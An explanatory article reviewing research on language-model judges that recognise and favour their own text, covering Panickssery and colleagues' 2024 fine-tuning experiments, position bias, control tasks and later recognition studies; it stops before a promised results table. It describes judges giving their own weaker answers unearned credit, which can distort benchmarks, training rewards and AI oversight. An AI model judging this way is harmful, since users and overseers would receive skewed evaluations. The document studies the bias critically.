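# Self-recognition and self-preference in language-model judges

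## How language models judge text, and what self-preference and self-recognition mean

A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers and researchers also use language models as judges. A judge receives a question with one or more answers and rates the answers' quality. Often the judge itself wrote one of the answers, and many judges rate their own answers higher than the quality warrants, a tendency called self-preference. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by other models or people. It is a separate property that might explain self-preference, but the link between the two is in dispute.

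Model judges became common in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 as a judge of chatbots' answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a travel post about Hawaii. Such requests have no answer key, and older automatic measures, which compare an answer with a reference text, work badly on them. Human ratings work but are slow and expensive. GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

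The harm a biased judge does depends on how it is used. On a benchmark that ranks models by a judge's verdicts, a model that resembles the judge can rank higher than it should. In training, developers use a judge's scores as a reward in place of human ratings, and the model drifts towards whatever scores well. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, warn that the bias can grow if a model learns from its own feedback. A judge may also choose which of several candidate answers a user sees. If it wrongly picks its own, the user never sees the better answer, and nobody is likely to notice. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, also list AI oversight, in which models check the work of other models.

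### Two formats, and how to read a score

In the pairwise format, the judge receives two answers to the same question and chooses one, though some prompts also allow a tie. In the individual format, it receives a single answer and accepts, rejects or scores it. Zheng and colleagues point out that both formats have practical drawbacks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (10 models make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950), while individual scores may not reflect small differences between answers and tend to change from one judge to another.

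The printed verdict is a crude measurement, so many experiments read the probabilities behind it. Panickssery and colleagues instruct the judge to reply with only "1" or "2". Before it prints anything, the model has already assigned a probability to each of those tokens, and the score for the first text is

score = P("1") / (P("1") + P("2")).

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.60 to "1", 0.20 to "2" and the rest to irrelevant tokens, the first text scores 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. A judge that gives the first text a score of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 would both print "1", so only the probabilities distinguish them.

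Ratings on a scale can be scored similarly, by multiplying each possible rating by its probability and adding the results. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which uses GPT-4o to rate answers from 0 to 100, gives the example of a judge that puts 60% on "30" and 40% on "40", for a score of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced this weighting in *G-EVAL* because models asked for a number from 1 to 5 tend to print the same whole number repeatedly, which produces ties. GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities at the time, so they sampled its answer 20 times and used the frequencies. Other experimenters use the printed number. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, score single items from 1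 to 7 on four criteria, with three repetitions of each.

Panickssery and colleagues compare individual ratings with pairwise scores by dividing the judge's rating of its own text by the sum of its ratings for both texts. If the judge rates its own summary 4.2 and the other 2.8, the score is 4.2 / 7.0 = 0.60. With ratings from 1 to 5, this score must lie between 1/6 and 5/6, so self-preference will tend to look milder in the individual format even if the judge behaves the same way in both.

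### Position bias and its correction

Pairwise judging has a well-known flaw called position bias, which is a judge's tendency to choose a text because of its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice, which made pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 chose the same answer in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%, and most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. This test is hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart, but the bias also appears with texts by different authors. In the summarisation experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. These models are old, but the flaw persists in newer ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark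 for judges that handle images as well as text, reports order sensitivity that varies widely from judge to judge.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the most common remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the texts. Suppose a judge gives its own text 0.8 when that text comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The corrected score is the average, (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65. One can read the two scores as an underlying preference of 0.65, raised by 0.15 when the text comes first and lowered by 0.15 when it comes second. A judge that always chose the first text would give its own text 1 and then 0, which averages to 0.5, the same score as a judge with no preference at all.

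Averaging the scores from the two orders assumes that position helps the first text as much as it hurts the second, which cannot hold when scores are close to 0 or 1. It also hides how much the judge's choices depended on position. On XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, Llama 2's choice flipped with the order in about three quarters of the pairs, yet its average self-preference score was 0.51, which looks like indifference.

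Experimenters who work with printed verdicts combine the two orders in different ways. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times and call everything else a tie. Chen and colleagues let a clear verdict in one order override a tie in the other. If the judge in the example printed a win for its own text the first time and a tie the second, the result would count as a tie under the first rule and as self-preference under the second. Rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

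### Recognition, preference, and when preference is harmful

Self-recognition is how well a model distinguishes text it generated from text by others. Self-preference is how far it chooses its own text over theirs or scores it higher. These definitions follow Panickssery and colleagues, who use "self" in an empirical sense, without claiming that a model has any notion of itself. The two can be measured in nearly the same way. In the pairwise version, the judge sees an article and two unlabelled summaries, one of them its own. One prompt asks "Can you tell me which summary you wrote?" and the other asks which summary it prefers. Both answers yield a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as chance.

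These definitions allow a model to show self-preference without self-recognition, or to recognise its own text without being biased towards it. A model that writes terse summaries and rates terse summaries highly will favour its own text over a wordier rival's, but it may still do no better than chance when asked which summary it wrote. Another model might open every summary with the same stock phrase and reliably identify its own text by that phrase. If it judges which summary is better only by factual accuracy, it will choose its own exactly as often as its own is more accurate.

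A judge can be right to choose its own text. Suppose the question is 17 × 6, the judge earlier answered 102, and another model answered 112. If the judge picks 102, that is legitimate self-preference, because its answer is better. If the answers were swapped and the judge still picked its own, that would be harmful self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, call the two "recognized merit" and "unearned credit". A raw rate of self-preference combines them. For example, a model that beats a weak rival on every question should choose itself every time, so its rate should be 100%.

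Separating them requires an outside standard of quality. Chen and colleagues used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, where an answer key or a test run determines which answer is correct. Summaries have no answer key, but a partial check is possible. If two judges applied the same standard to the same pairs of summaries, their self-preference scores would add up to 1. For example, if one gave its own summaries 0.6 against the other's, the other would give its own 0.4. Panickssery and colleagues found sums above 1, so on some of the summaries each judge prefers its own, and they cannot both be right by a common standard. The sums do not show which judge is wrong or why. Two judges with different standards, each writing summaries to fit its own, would produce the same pattern.

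### What researchers saw in 2023

The first reports could not make these distinctions. Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology and compared the win rates that model judges and people gave to six chatbots. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data were too limited to establish a bias. They also noted that it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which has remained a problem for research on the subject.

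In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 16 models judge each other's answers to 50 questions, and called the models' tendency to prefer their own answers "egocentric bias". In the later revision of their paper, GPT-4 scores 0.78 and ChatGPT 0.58, compared with 0.24 for random choice (presumably because an answer had to win in both orders, which happens by chance a quarter of the time). Panickssery and colleagues, citing the 2023 version, describe GPT-4 as scoring below GPT-3.5, so the ranking deserves little weight. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may simply write better answers than its weaker rivals. They tried to rule this out with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer, and found nearly equal values for all the models they checked. Because these models differ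 so much in strength, it is more likely that BERTScore is insensitive than that their answers were equally good.

Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, studied a different kind of judge, which scores a summary by adding up the log-probabilities that a model assigns to the summary's tokens, rather than by answering a question about quality. This method assumes that better text is more probable. They ran 20 such scorers on summaries of 500 articles from each of two news collections. The scorers tended to give higher marks to summaries from the model they were built on, most of all when size and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specific dataset) also matched. The effect was stronger when the scorer was given only the article, without a human-written reference summary. This preference is nearly built into the method, since a model writes by choosing tokens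 to which it assigns high probability, and the scorer gives higher marks to more probable tokens.

All three papers recorded a pattern, and none of them changed a suspected cause to see whether the pattern changed with it.

### The causal hypothesis and its rivals

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues hypothesised that a judge favours its own text because it recognises the text as its own. They tested this by fine-tuning judges to recognise their own text.

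A judge could also favour its own text for reasons unrelated to authorship. The simplest is that its text is better. Models are chosen as judges because they are strong, and strong models usually write good answers. A fair reader who didn't know who wrote each answer would also choose these models' answers more often than not.

Judges may also favour their own text because it is more predictable to them. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given model. The model assigns a probability to each token based on the tokens before it, and perplexity is low when the actual tokens had high probabilities. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model because it tends to generate tokens to which it assigns high probability. If judges rate text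 more highly because it is predictable, they will favour their own text, but they will favour other text just as much when it is equally predictable. Chae and colleagues credit this explanation to Wataoka and colleagues (2024) and list it alongside self-recognition as a proposed source of the bias.

The remaining possibility is that the judge prefers a text because it matches the answer the judge would give if asked. A model that miscalculates 17 × 6 as 112 when writing may well make the same mistake when judging. It will then prefer 112 to the correct answer, 102, whoever wrote it. This looks like harmful self-preference, but the cause is a repeated arithmetic error.

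On matters of taste, a judge may favor a text because it shares the writer's standards. Liu, Iter and colleagues had GPT-4 score news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5's summaries received the higher average score even in cases where human readers preferred the freelancers' work. They guessed that either good summaries are hard to rank or a model applies the same criteria when it grades as when it writes. The human readers barely agreed with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). GPT-4 had written none of the summaries, so correct recognition of its own text cannot explain the result. Shared criteria could explain it, and so could the predictability of GPT-3.5's text to GPT-4, if two models from the same developer write alike.

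## The 2024 experiment that linked recognition to preference

The idea that judges favour their own text because they recognise it comes from one set of experiments on news summaries. Panickssery and colleagues measured recognition and preference in three models, trained two of them to recognise their own summaries, and checked whether preference rose as well. GPT-3.5's preference for its own summaries rose a great deal, but it is much less clear that recognition was the reason.

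### The untrained judges

The experiments used 1,000 news articles from each of two collections with human-written summaries: XSUM, where each summary is one sentence, and CNN/DailyMail, where each is a list of three or four short highlights. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 summarised every article in the same form. The experimenters stripped bullet points and introductory phrases from the models' summaries and matched their punctuation to that of the human ones, which removed the most obvious clues to authorship. Each model then judged its own summaries against those of the other two models and the human writers, once for authorship and once for quality.

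GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The other two models were close to guessing. GPT-3.5's average recognition score was 0.54 on XSUM and 0.48 on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2's was about 0.51 on both. The paper reports better-than-chance recognition for all three, but Llama 2 could only tell its summaries from human ones. It failed completely to distinguish them from GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's, and GPT-3.5 struggled to distinguish its own from GPT-4's. A judge that claimed whichever summary looked better would fail in the same way, since stronger models usually write better summaries.

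In the individual format, where the judge saw one summary and answered yes or no to whether it had written it, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance. GPT-4 still usually answered no, even for its own summaries. It gave "yes" an average probability below 0.2 for every source, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gave "yes" more than 0.7 regardless of the source.

GPT-4's reversal rate of 25% is an average over both questions and both collections. But on CNN/DailyMail, swapping the order of the summaries reversed its verdict on quality in 9% of pairs and its verdict on authorship in 38%. It preferred its own summary in both orders 88% of the time and identified it in both orders 60% of the time. So in at least 28% of pairs, GPT-4 consistently preferred a summary that it could not consistently identify as its own. This fits poorly with the idea that a judge first recognizes its own text and then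 prefers it, although a judge might respond to signs of authorship that it fails to use when asked directly about authorship.

The NeurIPS version of the paper adds a comparison with human readers, absent from the April 2024 preprint, that helps show whether GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was excessive. Twenty annotators made 900 choices between the models' summaries. They preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time, GPT-4's to Llama 2's 63% of the time, and GPT-3.5's to Llama 2's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred its own summaries 88% of the time on CNN/DailyMail, but that figure includes comparisons with human-written summaries, which it preferred least. Even if GPT-4 chose its own summary in all of those, it must have done so in at least about 82% of its comparisons with the other two models, assuming that the average weights the three rivals equally. The same calculation for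 XSUM gives a minimum of only 39%, which is too low to show whether GPT-4 favored its own summaries more than the annotators did.

Panickssery and colleagues conclude that the models' self-preference is disproportionate to the real differences in quality. The human figures aren't enough to support that conclusion. If GPT-4's summary were slightly better every time, a perfectly consistent judge would choose it every time, while annotators who often disagree or guess might choose it 60% of the time. Roytburg and colleagues re-tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on this summarisation task in 2026. They found no harmful self-preference left once they compared each judge's votes for its own inferior summaries with its votes for other models' inferior summaries.

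### Training a judge to recognise its own text

For the main experiment, Panickssery and colleagues split each collection into 500 articles for training and 500 for testing. Each training example contained the recognition question, an article, two summaries and the correct answer, "1" or "2". The judge had written one summary, and another model or a human had written the other. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface and Llama 2 with their own code, and left GPT-4 as it was. Some training runs used only 2 or 10 examples.

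The training method, supervised learning with cross-entropy loss, adjusts the model to reduce a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. At p = 0.60 the penalty is 0.51, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.01. Training therefore keeps raising the probability of the correct answer long after the model starts choosing it.

The trained judges then answered both questions about the test articles. Their training had contained only questions about authorship, not quality. The table gives the scores for GPT-3.5, including some of the control runs discussed below.

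| What GPT-3.5 learned, and from which collection | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN/DailyMail: recognition | CNN/DailyMail: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognition, 10 examples, XSUM | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Recognition, 500 examples, XSUM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Recognition, 500 examples, CNN/DailyMail | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
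| Which summary is longer, CNN/DailyMail | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Which has more vowels, CNN/DailyMail | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Which is more readable, CNN/DailyMail | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Always answer "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recognition rose to about 0.9 or higher on the collection used for training, and preference rose with it. Much of the gain carried over to the other collection, so GPT-3.5 had learned more than the style of one summary format. The two scores fall close to a straight line when plotted against each other. Recognition and preference differ by at most 0.10 in every GPT-3.5 run, including those missing from the table.

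The results for Llama 2 are much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The paper says both models exceeded 90% recognition after 500 examples, but in its tables Llama 2 scores 0.45 on XSUM after training on XSUM, and 0.59 on CNN/DailyMail after training on CNN/DailyMail. The closest figure to the claim is 89%, on XSUM, which excludes every pair in which the order changed the verdict.

Some of Llama 2's figures also contradict each other. After training on two XSUM examples, it has a preference score of 0.905 on CNN/DailyMail, yet its verdicts there reversed with the order in 99.7% of pairs. A judge whose verdict reverses must give its own text less than 0.5 in one of the two orders, so its average for that pair is below 0.75. The two figures can't both be right, and they appear in the preprint and the published version. The linear relation is therefore well supported only for GPT-3.5.

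### Do the two answers agree on single examples?

Average recognition and average self-preference can rise together even if a judge recognises its text in one set of test items and prefers it in another. To check for this, Panickssery and colleagues computed Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. One ranking orders the test items by how confidently the judge claims its own summary, and the other by how confidently it prefers that summary. Tau is the share of pairs of items that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

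For the untrained GPT-3.5, tau was 0.41 on XSUM, which means that the rankings agreed in about 70% of comparisons. The paper says that this correlation "does not change meaningfully" as recognition improves. The figures for GPT-3.5 say otherwise. After training on 500 XSUM examples, tau was 0.74 on XSUM, and on CNN/DailyMail it went from 0.37 to 0.82. Training on CNN/DailyMail had a smaller effect there: tau only reached 0.42, although recognition and preference were both above 0.95. (When nearly every confidence is close to 1, tiny differences decide the ranking, so this may mean little.)

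The untrained Llama 2 recognized its own XSUM summaries no better than chance, yet its tau was 0.73, the highest of any untrained judge. It tended to label the summaries it preferred as its own. The recognition and preference answers can therefore match closely even when a model can't recognize its own writing.

### The argument that recognition is the cause

Training changed recognition and preference together. To show that recognition causes preference, one must also rule out that preference influences recognition and that fine-tuning produces the same pattern whatever it teaches. A separate experiment approached the question differently, changing what the judge was told about who wrote the text but not the text itself.

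Panickssery and colleagues worried that the quality of the summaries could explain both recognition and preference. If fine-tuning had made GPT-3.5 a better writer, its summaries would deserve more votes, and the judge might recognise them because they were better. To test this, they had judges compare summaries by the fine-tuned models with summaries by the originals. The new summaries scored 0.46 on average, slightly below the old ones, and scored above 0.51 in only 22% of the combinations of judge and collection. These figures exclude runs in which the model's writing had deteriorated. In the preprint, Panickssery and colleagues mention summaries that contained only the characters "1" and "2".

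Comparing old summaries with new ones rules out better writing as the explanation, but the quality of the summaries could not have changed anyway, because, as the paper describes the set-up, the trained judges evaluated summaries that the models had written before training. A more serious possibility is that the judge decides which summary is better and then claims that one as its own. The comparison can't rule this out. The fine-tuning is some evidence against it, because the training examples concerned only authorship, yet the judges' preferences changed too. But this inference holds only if training changed nothing besides recognition that affects preference.

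The control tasks were meant to address such side effects. Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the one with the better Flesch-Kincaid readability score, which is based on word and sentence length. They trained two further versions to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. These models fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference as those trained on recognition. Panickssery and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that a judge's self-preference changes with its self-recognition, however the change in recognition comes about.

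The controls can just as easily support the opposite interpretation. After training on length with CNN/DailyMail summaries, GPT-3.5 has a recognition score of 0.17 and a preference score of 0.19 on that dataset. On both questions, it picks the other author's summary about 75% of the time in both orders. GPT-3.5's summaries were probably shorter in most pairs, and the model had probably learned to pick the longer summary whatever the question. The prompts encourage this because they share a layout and an instruction to answer only "1" or "2", and differ mainly in the question. If training on length can change the answers to two unrelated questions, training on recognition can change the answers to the question about quality in the same way. GPT-3.5 would then score 0.96 and 0.97 because it was answering the recognition question both times.

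The constant and random versions don't help decide between these readings. A judge that always answers "1" scores 0.5 on both questions when the two orders are averaged, so it would fall on any line through the middle of the plot.

In the remaining experiment, Panickssery and colleagues added a note naming the source after each summary, then asked an untrained judge which summary it preferred. The notes were correct in one condition and swapped in the other. Only the notes changed, so neither the quality nor the style of the summaries can explain a difference between the two conditions.

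| Self-preference score | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2, CNN/DailyMail | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled with their own name. This is good evidence that a judge's belief about authorship can change its verdict, but it doesn't show that an unaided judge forms such a belief, which the hypothesis requires. A model might also favour a name for its reputation. On CNN/DailyMail, the labels hardly mattered. GPT-4 still gave its own summaries a score of 0.89 when the label credited them to someone else. It may have recognised them despite the label or simply liked them better; the experiment can't distinguish the two. Llama 2's results were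 odd again. Its score on CNN/DailyMail was 0.505 without labels and 0.97 with them, whether the labels were right or wrong.

Chae and colleagues, who published a study of such labels in 2026, describe the 2024 finding as a correlation and say the sources of self-preference are still contested.

### The confidence objection

A judge's recognition and preference scores both depend on which text it chooses and how much probability it assigns to that choice. Training that makes a model more confident can therefore raise both scores without changing any of its choices. Suppose a judge chooses its own summary in 70% of pairs and assigns each choice a probability of 0.60. Its score is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.54. If training raises that probability to 0.95 and the choices stay the same, the score becomes 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. If the judge chooses its own summary equally often on both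 questions, its recognition and preference scores will rise together from 0.54 to 0.68, and a plot of one against the other will show a straight line.

Panickssery and colleagues report that training on recognition made the judges more confident in their pairwise choices, and they show this by plotting GPT-3.5's answers after 0, 10 and 500 examples. The scores for individual pairs gathered around 0.5 and in the corners where both scores are high or both are low. A very confident judge produces this pattern because it scores near 1 if it picks its own text in both orders, near 0 if it picks the other text both times, and near 0.5 if it picks the same position both times. The control runs strengthen the objection, since models that had learned nothing about authorship ended up on the same line.

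Greater confidence alone can't explain the largest effects, however, because GPT-3.5's verdicts also changed. Before training, it leaned slightly against its own summaries on CNN/DailyMail, scoring 0.48 and 0.43. More confidence in the same choices would have lowered those scores, but after training on that collection they rose to 0.96 and 0.97. The share of pairs in which GPT-3.5 claimed its own summary in both orders rose from 15% to 93%, and the share in which it preferred its own in both orders rose from 15% to 96%.

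The broader version of the objection is that the judge had learned a rule for choosing between "1" and "2" and applied it to every question of that form. The individual format partly tests this, because the judge answers yes or no about authorship and rates quality from 1 to 5, and a rule for choosing between "1" and "2" has no obvious use in either case.

The results on CNN/DailyMail are mixed. Recognition training on that dataset raised GPT-3.5's individual recognition score against GPT-4's summaries from 0.49 to 0.72, while its preference score stayed at 0.49. (The table of preference scores is labeled "self-recognition", apparently by mistake, since the previous table already gives the recognition scores.) Against human summaries, recognition rose from 0.52 to 0.89 and preference from 0.52 to 0.63. But training on readability instead also raised preference, to 0.58, which is more than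 half of that increase. Recognition training had a larger effect on XSUM. After training on that dataset, GPT-3.5's preference for its own summaries over human ones rose from 0.53 to 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the readability control.

Some of the effect remains when the format changes from pairwise comparisons to ratings, mostly against human summaries, but the recognition and preference scores no longer match closely. Self-preference tends to look milder in ratings. Still, if recognition drove preference as directly as the pairwise plot suggests, the rise in recognition against GPT-4 should have changed the ratings at least slightly.

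A better test would train a judge to identify another author's text as its own, because a general rise in confidence would not explain a shift in preference toward that author. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* and found that the preference did shift, which answers part of the objection.

### What the paper leaves unproved

Panickssery and colleagues present their results as "initial evidence" and write that correlation alone doesn't prove the hypothesis. They think proving it would require tools that did not yet exist for inspecting a model's internal mechanisms. But they also conclude that potential confounders cannot explain the correlation, which is a stronger claim than the control runs support.

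Panickssery and colleagues were more cautious in the preprint, where a paragraph absent from the NeurIPS version says that the experiments support the causal hypothesis "without fully validating it". They also explained why more controls might not help. Suppose a model recognises its own text by its verbosity. Training the model to judge verbosity could then raise both recognition and preference, but verbosity would be the means of recognition rather than a competing explanation for the preference.

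This is a fair point, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any feature that distinguishes a judge's text from other text could count as a means of recognition. One test is to see how the judge rates wordy summaries written by others. A judge that favours wordiness itself will favour those too, while one that uses wordiness only to identify its own text should stop favouring them once it has other evidence that someone else wrote them.

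Panickssery and colleagues also distinguish two claims. Their hypothesis is that judges that are better at recognising their own output show stronger self-preference. The other claim is that a judge prefers a particular summary because it recognises that summary as its own. They say that their controls do not add support for this second claim, although most readers will take it from the paper's title. They also had no ground truth for the quality of each summary, and they acknowledge in the paper's checklist that they report no error bars or significance tests.

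The experiment's evidence comes from one task and three models. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), which tested a larger and more varied group of models at about the same time, found no general self-preference. It suggests that the disagreement might be due to the summarisation task, the small number of models, the short and structured texts, or different versions of the models.

Panickssery and colleagues proposed testing the claim about single examples by paraphrasing a judge's text until the judge no longer recognises it, then checking whether its preference for the text also disappears. They had not run this experiment.

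## How well models recognise their own text

Recognition can explain self-preference only if judges recognise their own text without special training. Some recent models pick out their own answers well above chance when shown them alongside another model's. Most of that ability disappears when they are shown one text at a time, and part of the rest comes from labelling whichever text looks better as their own. Published results conflict largely because experimenters ask the question in different ways.

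### Human text as the alternative

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024), in *Me, Myself, and AI*, asked models to tell their own text from text written by people. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, reuse the task and describe it in detail. The model reads the opening 128 characters of a human text and continues it. The experimenters pair its continuation with the real one and label the two authors "Entity 1" and "Entity 2". In one version of the test, the model says which entity it is. In the other, it sees a new pair of texts and assigns each to one of the entities. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both versions.

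Neither version requires much self-knowledge. A model can assign new texts to the entities by matching their style, without identifying who wrote them. To say which entity it is, it also needs the information that it is a machine, because the other author is always human. A model with no information about its own writing habits could therefore pass by choosing the text that sounds like a chatbot. Even so, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed across models but clearly above chance for some.

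*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) used longer excerpts from the same texts, along with three collections of summaries and similar tasks. In pairwise tests, the chat version of Llama 3 8B distinguished its own text from human text in all four collections, and from other models' text in three. But its texts were often longer than the others, and it was using length as a clue. After the experimenters trimmed all texts to the same length, it could still tell its own text from human text, mostly at a lower rate, but it lost most or all of its ability to tell its text from that of other chat models.

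Length can be a legitimate cue for self-recognition if a model has accurate information about how long its own texts tend to be. But a model can also detect a difference in length without correctly identifying which text is its own. The base version of Llama 3 8B, which had not yet had chat training, wrote longer news summaries than the alternatives. It used length to decide which summaries were its own, but attributed the longer ones to someone else.

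### Other models' text as the alternative

*Self-Recognition in Language Models*, published in the same month as the paper by Laine and colleagues, tested whether models could tell their own answers from those of other models. Each of ten models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, wrote questions intended to reveal who had answered them, like the security questions a bank asks its customers. All ten models answered the questions without being told their purpose, and the experimenters removed answers that named a model or its developer. They then showed each model two, three or five answers, one of them its own, and asked it to pick the one it had written. This produced more than 45,000 verdicts per model.

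Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that cannot recognise its text should score 50%, so GPT-3.5 was systematically picking Opus's answers as its own. Across the group, models picked the stronger model's answer, whether or not they had written it. The resulting ranking of models roughly matched public leaderboards, with GPT-4 as the clear exception. The overall pattern stayed the same when the experimenters asked each model which of the same answers it preferred.

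A shared standard of quality would explain this. If two models used the same standard and each claimed the better answer as its own, their accuracies would add up to 100%, as would their preference scores. The accuracies of Opus and GPT-3.5 add up to 118%. Some self-recognition could explain the excess, but so could careless judging by GPT-3.5, since random errors would raise its accuracy from the 12% expected under a shared standard towards 50%.

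Some models also had recognisable habits. Llama 3 70B often complimented the user or expressed excitement about the question, and Claude 3 Opus often began by half-refusing. With answers limited to 100 words, Opus's accuracy was 0.82 when its answer had an introductory phrase of this sort and 0.62 when it had neither a preamble nor a refusal. Llama 3 70B scored 0.80 with a preamble, 0.88 with a refusal and 0.67 with neither. Both models were therefore above chance even without these clues, but both also ranked high in the shared order of preference, so they may have been picking their own answers only because those answers looked good. Averaged over all ten models, accuracy on answers with neither clue was 0.505, but individual models ranged from 0.37 to 0.67. Pure guessing would not produce that range, but a shared order of preference would, while keeping the average near 0.5.

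In a further test, the experimenters hid the questions and had models choose between answers to two different questions. A model's style should still be visible, but it is harder to say which answer is better. Accuracy moved towards 0.5 for many models.

### One text at a time

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 short texts of about 100 words and 100 longer ones of about 500 words. Every model read each of the 2,000 texts separately and answered yes or no when asked if it had written the text. In another test, it picked the author from a list of the ten models.

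A model that always denied writing the text would be right 90% of the time, because other models wrote 90% of the texts. On average, the models scored 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and none did better than 90.0%. When asked to name the author, they were right 10.3% of the time on one set and 10.9% on the other, where guessing would give 10%. Only five models ever named themselves on the short texts, and four on the long ones. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so it was right only about its own texts.

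On the long texts, 97.7% of all guesses went to the GPT and Claude families, which had written 40% of those texts. The reasoning that four of the models printed suggests why, as they often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier models and credited them with the better writing. GLM 4.5 claimed nearly half of the texts as its own, and when asked who it was, it answered "Claude" half the time. Bai and colleagues think these two errors are connected, because GLM associated good writing with Claude and identified itself as Claude. Telling the models in advance which ten models had written the texts changed little.

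These results are good evidence that the models could not name authors. The yes-or-no test is harder to interpret, because a judge with moderate ability can score below the 90% accuracy it would get by always saying no. Suppose a judge says yes to 40% of its own texts and to 20% of other models' texts. It has some ability to recognise its own texts, but its accuracy is only 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.76. Bai and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of a judge's yes answers that are correct with the share of its own texts that it says yes to. No model reached 0.30. The judge in this example would score 0.25, so a low F1 doesn't rule out moderate ability either.

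The base rate also makes "no" a sensible answer. If a judge is one of ten equally likely authors of a text, it should claim the text only when the evidence outweighs the nine-to-one odds against its authorship. GPT-5 reasoned similarly in one case, leaning towards "no" to avoid claiming authorship without certainty.

### How the set-up changes the result

St. Amand and colleagues tried to explain these disagreements by varying the set-up while keeping the models and texts the same. They tested 21 models from seven developers and ran three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 24 judges. Every model answered 250 prompts: 100 from ordinary chatbot conversations, 50 requests to summarise how-to articles, 50 programming tasks and 50 questions from a safety collection, such as how to forge a bank statement to get a loan.

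The judges were given the answers either in pairs or one at a time. In the individual format, they were told in the prompt that half of the texts were their own, and the score was the average of a judge's accuracy on its own texts and its accuracy on others'. A judge that labelled 40% of its own texts and 20% of others' as its own would score (0.40 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.60, and one that labelled none as its own would score 0.50.

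The experimenters also varied where the text appeared in the conversation. In the usual arrangement, a single user message contains the request, the answers and the question about authorship. In the alternative, each answer appears as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then says that another model's text may have replaced it. The experimenters tested all the judges in the first arrangement and 13 of them in the second as well.

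The table gives results for some of the judges. Each figure estimates the judge's accuracy against an author of equal strength. Strength is measured by Arena Elo, a rating computed from people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judges ran without step-by-step reasoning.

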